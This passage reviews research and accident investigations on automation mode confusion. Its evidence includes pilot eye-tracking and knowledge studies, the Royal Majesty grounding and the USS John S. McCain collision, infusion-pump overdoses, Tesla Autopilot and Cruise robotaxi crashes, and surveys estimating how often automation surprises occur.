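These rates are close to what random glancing would produce. Glances of 0.4 seconds that add up to 2.5% of the flight average about one every 16 seconds. If the glances were random, the chance of a pilot not looking in the 20 seconds after a mode change would be e^(−20/16), or about 29%. The display draws a green box around a new mode for ten seconds to attract attention, but the pilots missed at least that share of changes. The calculation is rough, because pilots look at the annunciation more in some phases of flight than in others, and uneven glancing would raise the expected figure. Still, there is little evidence here that the box drew their attention.

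Björklund and colleagues (2006) found a similar miss rate with 12 professional pilots. Six crews flew from Amsterdam to London twice in a Boeing 737 simulator, swapping roles between flights. The researchers had usable eye-tracking data for 418 of the 521 mode changes. The pilots looked at the annunciation within 10 seconds after 47% of these 418 changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. After the other 40%, they did not look within 20 seconds. Whether a pilot or the automation had changed the mode made no significant difference.

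The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot checked 65%. The average is about 60%, which suggests that 40% is the share each pilot missed on average, rather than the share both missed. If the pilots checked independently, both would miss about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35).

A second pilot may not catch what the first misses, because automation can draw both pilots' attention away from the same instruments. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked both pilots' eyes in 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the autopilot was on, the flying pilot's average time on the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, fell from 213 to 48 seconds per segment of flight, while time on the navigational display rose from 18 to 53 seconds. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction, though by less, and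 did not make up for what the flying pilot had stopped watching.

More deliberate cross-checking may help crews notice problems sooner. Van Dijk and colleagues (2011) tested six Airbus A320 crews with a slowly growing disagreement between the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings. Crews who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the problem sooner, but an association among only six crews cannot establish that the extra checks were the cause.

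### Calling out modes without looking

Many airlines require pilots to call out each mode change so that both pilots know the current mode. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, crews were supposed to notice a change, check it on the mode display and then call it out. Mumaw and colleagues report that the crews made only 146 callouts for the 521 changes. In 114 of those callouts, the pilot spoke before looking at the mode display, so only 32 followed the intended order.

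A pilot who has just pressed a button knows which mode should appear and can announce it without looking at the display. The other pilot hears this as confirmation, but the callout may only repeat what the first pilot intended. If the button did not work, or the automation chose another mode, the callout could make the crew more confident in a mistake. A callout made before looking can still be useful if the pilot checks the display a moment later. But a recording of a correct callout does not show that anyone had read the display by then.

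### How far the eye-tracking results apply

Other studies show that attention to the annunciation depends strongly on the task. Sarter reviewed work by Huettig and colleagues (1999), Dill and Young (2015) and Lefrancois and colleagues (2018), among others. The figures come from her review and one by Mumaw and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Time on the mode annunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Huettig and colleagues | Airbus A340 flights and instrument approaches | 4.7%, pilot flying |
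| Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens | Boeing 747-400, a one-hour flight | 2.5% |
| Lefrancois and colleagues | Airbus A320, automatic approach | 2% for each pilot |
| Lefrancois and colleagues | Airbus A320, abandoned landing | 16% for each pilot |
| Dill and Young | Approaches in a NASA research simulator, some with unexpected events | About 12%, at least one pilot looking |

In Dill and Young's simulator, the monitoring pilot glanced at the annunciation every 4 seconds on average and the flying pilot every 9.5 seconds, so pilots evidently can check modes often. These results do not contradict the 2.5% from an ordinary hour-long flight, because the demanding scenarios may have made these crews more alert to the automation and the 12% figure counts either pilot.

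The samples are small, from four crews in Huettig's study to 20 individual pilots in the 747-400 study. Pilots in a simulator also know somebody is watching, which might make them more careful than usual. Both main studies are missing some data because of equipment problems. In the 747-400 study, some of the reported averages cover 17 of the 20 pilots. Björklund and colleagues lost the data on about a fifth of the mode changes, and nobody knows whether the pilots checked those as often as the rest.

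A long gap between glances at an instrument does not always do harm. Dehais and colleagues (2017) found that some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at a basic indication such as airspeed or altitude during an approach and an unexpected go-around, but found no overall effect on performance. The danger depends on what changes during the gap and how much time the crew then has to respond.

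### Looking without understanding

Looking at the mode display more often would help only if pilots understood what they saw. Three times during each flight on the 747-400 simulator, the experimenters replaced the displayed mode with one that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode, ten at the second and ten at the third. In those 31 cases, only one pilot called out the mode as wrong.

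The false labels did not affect the aircraft, so a pilot who checked its speed and path would have found nothing wrong. Some pilots may have noticed the odd label and dismissed it, so the result is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it first appears. But a pilot who dismisses a strange label because the aircraft is behaving normally is also likely to notice a real mode error late.

A second test on the same flight used a real mode that affected the descent. After the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the aircraft went into VNAV ALT, a mode that holds altitude and does not start the descent automatically. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the correct mode, VNAV PTH, before the top of descent. Nine of the other 16 looked at VNAV ALT during the cruise but did not change it. The remaining seven either did not look at it or had no usable eye-tracking data for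 that period.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why their aircraft had stayed level. Mumaw and Billman use this result in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* to warn that looking at an indication does not show that a pilot understood it. Eye tracking alone cannot show whether the nine pilots failed to register the last part of the label or read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent.

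A pilot may look at a display while listening to a complicated radio message or thinking about a holiday, and not take in what it shows. People who are concentrating on one thing can also miss something unexpected in the same place. In a psychology experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. It would also be a mistake to assume that pilots miss whatever they don't look at directly, because they can pick up movement at the edge of their vision.

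Diez and colleagues (2001) tested memory as well as gaze. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during flights on a desktop simulator and asked them what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well. They often knew that some mode was active but could not say which, especially for the different forms of VNAV. They tended to recall an indication correctly when they had looked at it 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer. Five pilots are too few for a general rule, but with short glances like the ones on the 747-400, pilots may see that a label is there without reading it properly.

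Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with what pilots say, know and, above all, do. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has almost certainly seen and understood the mode. By that standard, only four of the 20 pilots showed that they understood the mode in time.

### What pilots knew about the 737-300

If many pilots do not know what a mode will do, they will find out when it happens. Sarter and Woods tested this knowledge with 20 airline pilots, who each flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in the 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had line experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft and had no line experience on it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, and asked questions during quieter parts of the flight.

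Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots, when the autothrottle is still commanding takeoff thrust. Sixteen did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the instructor asked whether they would disconnect it, three realised that they had left out a step and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case. The pilots only described the procedure, so the result does not show how many would have failed in a real emergency. Some might have felt the throttles move and responded, though they would have lost time.

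The same pilots were good at routine work. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the tasks of changing a route, setting up a holding pattern, preparing an instrument approach and entering altitude restrictions. The gaps appeared when they had to predict what the automation would do or deal with something unusual:

- Only five expected both of the main autothrottle annunciations during takeoff, and three could not predict any.
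- Five knew the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available on the way down.
- Nine knew how the aircraft controls its speed in one kind of VNAV descent, and eight knew how it does so in the other.
- Seven knew no way to leave approach mode once the aircraft was following both radio beams, and three knew all the available ways.

Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. A crew told to turn away from other traffic could lose seconds trying this. The crew at Nagoya had similar trouble with go-around mode.

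Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees had trouble using LNAV to follow a particular course away from a radio beacon, compared with half of the experienced pilots. None of the trainees knew what would happen if they selected too high a climb rate in vertical speed mode, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. Five trainees could not describe how to program a temporary descent during the cruise, but every experienced pilot could. Five trainees entered a new target and then forgot to activate a mode that would use it, nine times in total. Only two experienced pilots did this, once each.

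These were the exceptions. On most of the difficult questions, including the abandoned takeoff, Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups. With only six trainees, they could have detected only large differences, and the pilots were volunteers, who may not be typical. Sarter and Woods also seem to have put some questions to fewer than 20 people. For example, the percentages reported for the lost glide path signal fit a group of 13. But the study shows that many pilots still had these gaps after a thousand hours in glass cockpits.

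### Explaining five surprises

A larger survey tested whether pilots could explain an automation surprise after it had happened. Mauro and colleagues gave each of 202 airline pilots written descriptions of three surprising events from a set of five, and could use the answers of 178. The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how that cause led to the aircraft's behaviour.

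| Event | Cause | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the radio beam leading to the runway and turns back towards it. | It met the beam too sharply to complete the turn in time. | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| During a level-off, the pilot selects an altitude below the aircraft, which keeps climbing. | The aircraft was already in altitude capture and did not respond to the new selection. | 44 of 89 (49%) |
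| The pilot selects a turn just after takeoff, but the aircraft flies straight ahead. | The automation does not allow the turn until the aircraft is higher. | 86 of 178 (48%) |
| The pilot enters a new runway, but the aircraft does not join the new approach. | The change left a gap in the programmed route. | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| The aircraft misses altitude restrictions during a correctly programmed VNAV descent. | The computer's calculations, which the pilot cannot see, depend on the aircraft's position, height and speed. | 19 of 89 (21%) |

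(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those are the numbers of pilots.)

Mauro and colleagues think the results reflect the complexity of the automation. A pilot flying by hand can also overshoot a radio beam, so pilots can understand the first event without special knowledge of the autopilot. Nothing in manual flying resembles an altitude capture that does not respond to a new target. The last two events depend on data and calculations inside the flight management computer.

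This is plausible, but other explanations are possible because there were only five events, which also differed in how familiar they were and how much detail their descriptions gave. Pilots had to answer even when an event didn't apply to their current aircraft, so some wrong answers may reflect unfamiliarity with another type. Blank answers counted as wrong, so pilots who were tired of the questionnaire could appear not to know the answers. Pilots may also have done better than they would in flight, because they had more time to think at a desk and already knew that something had gone wrong.

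Flight hours, years of experience and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict the quality of the explanations. Rank made no significant difference either, even though captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours and first officers about 2,400. Pilots who considered the flight management system predictable gave somewhat better explanations, but the survey cannot show whether that belief contributed to their understanding or resulted from it.

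Even thousands of hours of flying make little difference. Sarter and Woods suggest that weak feedback also makes it hard to learn from experience. A pilot whose aircraft fails to descend can select a simpler mode, start down and continue the flight without finding out why VNAV did not work. The problem may not recur for months, and by then the pilot may remember the workaround but still not know the cause.

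## The same failure in ships, hospitals and cars

Woods and Sarter found that doctors using computerised equipment in critical care had much the same problems as airline pilots. Ships and cars have modes too, and their operators also lose track of them. The resemblance to aviation is closest when a trained operator supervises a machine that acts by itself for long periods. It is weaker for a drug pump that changes mode only when somebody presses a button, and weaker still for a driverless car.

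### The Royal Majesty

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather with 1,509 people on board, and it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to an antenna cable that had come loose the day before.

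The autopilot was in NAV mode, in which it steers along a programmed track and corrects for wind and current. It took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable separated from the antenna far enough to interrupt the signal. Apart from a brief recovery, the receiver used dead reckoning for the rest of the voyage. The officers wanted the autopilot to keep the ship on the track, but it kept only the estimated position there.

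Dead reckoning misses any drift that the heading and speed inputs do not capture. If the average drift is c, the error after a time t is:

error = c × t

An error of 17 miles in about 33.5 hours is an average drift of half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. At the ship's average speed of nearly 19 knots, half a knot of sideways drift changes the direction of travel by only about 1.5 degrees, which is too little for anyone to see by looking out at the open sea.

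### Why no loud alarm sounded

The GPS receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and then continuously displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installer had not connected the receiver to an external alarm, and nothing changed on the main console.

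The autopilot also calculated a dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This check could detect a sudden jump in the GPS position. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log. They drifted away from the ship's true position together, so the difference stayed close to zero.

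The autopilot could still have detected the problem. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting, so its software did not check the marking. The industry's data standard did not specify how this kind of receiver should report dead reckoning. The NTSB attributed the mismatch partly to that gap, but said STN Atlas should have made the autopilot read the marking, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard.

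As at Amsterdam, a physical fault started the sequence, and the equipment then responded as its makers had intended. The Turkish aircraft's computer had labelled a false height as normal, while on the Royal Majesty the label was correct but the autopilot did not use it.

### What the officers could have noticed

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart reproduced the receiver's error. During the last four hours they had several better clues to the error.

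| Time on 10 June | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appears where the crew expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. | The chief officer takes it for that buoy, although glare prevents him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights. | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket. |
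| 21:45 and 22:00 | The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy. | He says yes, although he has not. |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead. | The second officer again takes no action. |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves unexpectedly. | The second officer switches to manual steering. The master runs to the bridge and finds Nantucket on the radar, but the ship grounds before it can turn. |

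The second officer explained his false report about the buoy by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had the radar on its 6-mile range, and the NTSB noted that the 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres below the keel, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

A second navigation receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, was working and gave the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found that their positions were about a mile apart. But if the ship drifted at a roughly steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

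The officers' experience may have made this worse. They knew what DR and SOL meant and had seen both on earlier voyages, when the receiver briefly lost its signal. On those occasions the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The officers had learned by trial and error to take the autopilot out of NAV mode before acknowledging the alarm, so that the map would stay still. They therefore had reason to expect that any GPS trouble would be obvious. The NTSB compared this with what Wiener and Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which operators stop checking the main indication and rely on the alarm that is supposed to back it up.

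The probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. It is hard to attribute his false report to a display. But he had been on watch for only the last two and a half hours of the drift that evening, and neither the other two watch officers nor the master had noticed anything wrong in the preceding day.

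The Royal Majesty's officers had a day and a half to discover the problem, compared with seconds or minutes for the crews in the aviation accidents, so lack of time cannot explain why they missed it. Poor observability better explains why they didn't notice for most of the voyage, because the display they relied on looked exactly as it would have if the ship had been on course.

### The USS John S. McCain

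On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the trouble began while the helmsman was controlling both steering and engine thrust. The commanding officer wanted a second sailor to share the work, so the crew set out to transfer thrust control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. One of them unintentionally transferred steering as well.

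The helmsman could not steer from his station and reported a loss of steering, but the steering worked throughout from the other station. The system was in backup manual mode, which had no safeguard against accidental transfers of control and let one station take over without the other's agreement.

A second mode problem then arose with the two throttles, which could be "ganged" to move together or left separate. According to the Naval Safety Command, the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, and the lee helmsman pulled back the throttle for the port propeller. The throttles were not ganged, so the starboard propeller kept turning at the higher speed and pushed the ship further to port. This is the older kind of mode error that Norman described.

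The NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, give several reasons why the crew did not recover. An emergency button on the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The lee helmsman was acutely fatigued, and the bridge team was not monitoring how he carried out orders. The NTSB also concluded that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that even the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust between two stations in backup mode.

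The destroyer's steering system accepted commands from whichever station had control, and the crew was mistaken about which station had it. Unlike the Royal Majesty's autopilot, the system was not steering toward a target of its own, so the accident lacked the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions, automation that acts without an immediate command. Gaps in the crew's understanding and weak feedback were enough to cause the accident.

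The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's inadequate oversight, which had led to the poor training and procedures. The simpler manual mode had been more dangerous in this case, and the NTSB also recommended that destroyers with this system use its computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency.

### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pump's target is that rate, but the clinician wants a dose that suits the patient. *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*, by Nemeth, Conran and colleagues, reconstructs a case in which the set rate differed from the appropriate one by a factor of 60.

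A trainee anaesthetist had to program a pump that held two syringes. The first drug, propofol, needed a rate in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The second, dexmedetomidine, was to run at 4 micrograms per kilogram per hour. Dexmedetomidine was new and missing from the pump's drug library, so the trainee planned to select sufentanil, a listed drug with similar settings, in its place. The supervising anaesthetist objected that other people in the room might think the patient was receiving sufentanil. It seemed safer to program the new drug explicitly.

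The pump had no button for clearing the old program. The trainee switched it off and on again, as he would have done with other pumps in the hospital, and expected the units to stay the same. He then chose a drug calculation mode and entered the patient's weight. This mode used micrograms per kilogram per minute by default, and the pump did not announce the change. The number 4 now meant:

4 µg/kg/min × 60 min/h = 240 µg/kg/h

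The patient was receiving an hour's worth of the drug every minute. The supervisor noticed that the patient's heart had slowed and that the syringe was much emptier than it should have been, and the two clinicians reversed the overdose.

This resembles the Strasbourg accident, where "33" could mean an angle or a rate of descent. In both cases the operator may have entered the right number for a different mode. The clinicians also discovered the error as pilots usually do, from the behaviour of the thing they were controlling. The display showed the current settings but not how much of the drug the patient had already received, or what the settings would do next.

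However, the trainee selected the new mode himself and missed a side effect of that selection, whereas an autoflight system can change mode by itself some time later. Better knowledge of the pump would have helped, but Nemeth and colleagues found that clinicians received little training on these devices and that pumps varied in how they behaved when switched on.

When hospitals report such events to the US Food and Drug Administration, manufacturers typically reply that the device performed as designed and blame human error. Nemeth and colleagues argue that when reports cluster around particular functions, the interface is at fault. That is a reasonable suspicion, but clinicians may also use those functions more often, and the reports do not record how often they used them safely. The 60-fold overdose is stronger evidence against the interface because each step that led to it is known.

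### How clinicians work around their devices

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, and David Woods had been studying operating-room equipment since about 1990. They analysed one incident that happened during heart surgery. A doctor started an automatic drip controller to lower a patient's blood pressure, and the device sounded an alarm. The doctor found a closed valve in the tube, opened it and restarted the device, which soon sounded the alarm again. By then the blood pressure was falling, so the doctor switched the device off. The pressure still fell to a dangerous level, and the staff later found that the whole bag of the drug had run into the patient. They had assembled the controller wrongly, so the drug could flow freely whether the device was on or off.

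The patient recovered. The cause was a mistake in assembly rather than a mode error, but the staff reasoned much like a pilot who assumes the autothrottle is holding the speed. They had switched the device off, so they looked elsewhere for the cause of the low pressure. A study of these controllers by Moll van Charante, Cook, Woods and colleagues (1993) also found ambiguous alarms and weak feedback about what the devices were doing.

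Obradovich and Woods (1996), in *Users as designers*, studied a pump that women with high-risk pregnancies used to prevent early labour. They interviewed the nurses who taught patients to use it, observed patients and tested the device on a bench. They found arbitrary sequences of button presses, mode errors, ambiguous alarms and displays in which users got lost. The nurses had changed how they set up the pump and what they taught, to keep patients away from the features most likely to cause trouble.

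Doctors did something similar when their operating rooms received a new computerised monitoring system, a case Cook and Woods described in 1996. The system let them rearrange its windows and menus. Doing so during an operation distracted them, so they set up a fixed layout beforehand and kept to it.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) call such adaptations tailoring and warn that brittle tailoring can become a hidden weakness. Both of the trainee's workarounds were of this kind. Programming the pump for sufentanil would probably have delivered the right dose but left the wrong drug name on the display. Switching the pump off cleared it on other models, but on this one it left him with a false idea of the units.

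These studies rest on interviews, observation and individual incidents, so they describe in detail how errors arise but cannot establish how often they occur. The same small group of researchers did much of the work in both aviation and medicine, and might have been more likely than others to see the same pattern in both fields.

### Driver assistance

Many new cars can hold their speed and distance from the car ahead while also steering to stay in the lane, but the driver has to supervise and be ready to take over. Tesla calls these functions Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer, and together they make up Autopilot. If the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer disengages, but the cruise control can remain on. The driver may not notice that the car is still holding its speed but no longer steering itself.

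The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found signs of this problem in an investigation it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and considered 467 of them relevant. In 111 of these, or 24%, the car left the road after the driver's inputs had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. The recall notice mentioned drivers who fail to recognise when Autosteer is cancelled or not engaged, which is mode confusion.

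Nobody knows how often drivers disengaged Autosteer by accident and carried on steering, so the 111 crashes can't be converted into a crash rate. Vehicle data also can't show what a driver believed. Some of these drivers may have known that Autosteer was off but reacted too late to keep the car on the road.

Pressing the accelerator on a Tesla overrides the cruise control, which then does not brake for obstacles until the driver releases the pedal. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was pressing the accelerator with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her companion.

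The driver wanted to go faster than the set speed, but the input he used to do so also removed part of the help he still expected from the car if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly in punitive damages. A verdict is not a technical finding, and searching for his phone would have been dangerous in any car. But his expectation that the car would help may help explain why he took his eyes off the road.

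In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas with the more capable Full Self-Driving system. It cited 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, some by driving through red lights. Some drivers complained that the system had given no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA said it would examine whether drivers had time to respond. A car that runs a red light is not doing what its designers intended, so these events are closer to faults than to mode confusion. But drivers, like pilots, find it hard to intervene in time when they don't know what the automation will do next.

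Drivers are also worse prepared than pilots. They need no special training for a particular model of car, they usually have no second person checking the displays, and at motorway speed they may have only a second or two to respond.

A fully self-driving car can still surprise its occupants, even though they no longer need to know which mode it is in. In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) put 30 people aged 18 to 84 in a simulated self-driving car and gave them a word puzzle to solve. The car sometimes played the wrong music, got a food order wrong or displayed a puzzling alert. The researchers called a reaction surprise if the reason for the car's behaviour soon became clear, confusion if it did not, and frustration if the behaviour also blocked what the person wanted. By these definitions, most of the pilots in earlier sections were confused as well as surprised.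 The experiment did not test mode confusion, because the participants were passengers with nothing to supervise.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

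Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some types of collision and to move out of the traffic after others. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, which led the car to pull over. One of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software neither identified them as a person's nor kept track of them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

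The misclassification makes this primarily a fault in the automation, and Cruise treated it as one when it recalled 950 cars to change the collision software. In San Francisco, the sensors supplied usable data, but the software misinterpreted it. In the Nord 262 and 737 MAX cases, by contrast, a broken or miscalibrated part gave the automation false data.

The car pulled over to get out of traffic, as programmed, and in that respect the case does resemble an automation surprise. Anybody watching would have wanted the car to avoid hurting the woman further, and moving out of traffic serves that goal only if nobody is under the car. The programmers had made the choice between stopping and moving depend on a classification that could be wrong, without a reliable check for a trapped person.

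But no trained operator was in the vehicle to misunderstand the automation, misread a display or stop the car, so explanations based on pilots' attention, training or mode awareness do not apply. The automation surprised the pedestrian, the bystanders and Cruise's own staff. A supervisor in the driver's seat might have kept the car where it was, but only by realising, in the few moments before it moved, that the woman was underneath and that the car was about to pull over.

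## How often surprises occur and how they are explained

Accident reports can't show how common automation surprises are, because nearly all surprises end harmlessly and nobody investigates them. Researchers have instead asked pilots to recall surprises, read the reports that pilots file voluntarily, and sent observers on ordinary flights.

### Surveys of pilots

The best-known estimate, from a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, is an average of about three surprises a year per pilot (de Boer and Hurts, 2017, *Automation surprise*). Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. A second paper on the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017), adds that only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

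The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per 110 flights. If a tenth of those lead to an undesired state, a pilot would have a reportable event about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts estimate one every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

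*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) found a similar figure. The 145 pilots surveyed reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in the previous year (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.41). A third reported none and about half reported one to three. The average would be about 1.8 without two pilots who gave very high answers, one of them more than 20.

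The surveys covered different events. The Dutch pilots described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", whatever the reason, while the Brazilian pilots counted only mode confusions. Most of the Brazilians (81%) flew the Boeing 737, and many heard of the survey through a crew association at one airline, Gol. The results suggested that Airbus pilots get confused less often, but only 12 of the Brazilians flew Airbus aircraft, too few to support that conclusion.

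Both averages depend on pilots' memories and on who chose to answer. They also leave out every confusion the pilot never discovered. A crew can fly for some time in a mode it did not intend, change to another mode for an unrelated reason, and never learn that anything was wrong. Pilots in the eye-tracking studies often failed to look at a new mode, so the undiscovered cases could easily outnumber the ones pilots remember.

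It is also hard to say whether surprises have become rarer. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline to respond to 16 statements about automation, and compared the answers with those Earl Wiener had collected a decade earlier at another airline. They found remarkably little change, but attitudes are only an indirect guide to how often surprises occur.

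### Voluntary incident reports

In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and receive some protection from penalties. MIT researchers searched the reports from 1990 to 1994 and found 184 in which the autoflight system had not done what the crew expected (Vakil, 1996, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*).

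Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion* attributes 74% of these reports to vertical navigation and 26% to horizontal navigation. Vakil gives 62.7% for vertical path and speed, but has a separate category for reports that involved both vertical and horizontal navigation. The two figures would agree if about 15% of the reports fell into that category and the magazine left them out, since 62.7 is about 74% of the remaining 85.

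On either count, most of the problems involved vertical control. An autopilot steers left or right by rolling the aircraft, but it can control height and speed with either pitch or thrust, so there are more combinations to keep track of. The three modes that the Brazilian pilots said had most often confused or surprised them were all forms of vertical navigation (VNAV).

But Vakil warns that the reports may exaggerate the difference. Controllers' radar displays measure altitude precisely, so a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to file a report and claim the protection.

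Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, repeated the exercise with airline crews' reports from 2012 and found 234 surprises. Of these, 55% happened during arrival and approach, and 13% during cruise. Surprises about altitude or vertical path were about twice as common as those about the aircraft's course.

The reports differ from the surveys in one telling respect, which is who noticed the problem.

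| Source | Pilots | Alerting system | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Boer and Dekker, Dutch survey | 94% (89% the respondent, 5% a colleague) | 7% | 0% |
| Albano and colleagues, Brazilian survey | 98% (81% the respondent, 17% a colleague) | 1% | 0% |
| Trippe and Mauro, US reports | 78% noticed first | Not counted separately | 20% noticed first or at the same time |

When an aircraft went off course, controllers noticed before the crew in 63% of the US reports. A pilot whose mistake a controller has pointed out has a strong reason to file a report, while one who corrects the same mistake unobserved may not bother, so the figure doesn't show that Dutch and Brazilian crews were more alert. Voluntary reports are therefore a poor guide to how often surprises happen, although they describe in detail how particular ones developed.

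### Two official reviews

After the crash at Nagoya, the FAA asked a team of specialists to study the interface between crews and automation on the airliners then in service. The team "frequently heard" about automation surprises in interviews, though its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996), does not estimate how often they occur. The team also heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. It concluded that the weaknesses it found existed regardless of manufacturer or airline and were not "just isolated human or machine errors".

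The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), made up of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, later updated this work with more data. It examined 734 voluntary reports, 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and observations from 9,155 ordinary flights. Mode selection errors played a part in 27% of the accidents, or about seven. The group had chosen accidents that involved control of the flight path, so the share among all airline accidents would be lower.

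The observed flights are useful because they include crews who had no reason to file a report. Trained observers rated how well each crew used the automation. In climbs and descents, the use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings. Some crews made every required check and callout and still became confused. Crews who avoided confusion had usually worked out beforehand what a mode would do.

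An observer can still see only what pilots do and say. The group also cautioned that the percentages in its accident and incident data do not represent how often anything happens in normal flying, and that few sources record cases where pilots stop a problem from developing.

Mode confusion clearly persisted between the two reviews, as the 2013 group reported. That finding is less independent than it looks, because Woods and Sarter took part in both reviews and also developed one of the main explanations.

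### Misuse and over-automation

One explanation is that pilots misuse sound aircraft. Woods and Sarter quote La Burthe, who wrote in 1997 that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to "crashes of trouble free aircraft". Designers gave them similar explanations, some citing "erratic" behaviour or "brain burps" by crews and others saying that their system was "logical to us" and that some people just didn't understand it.

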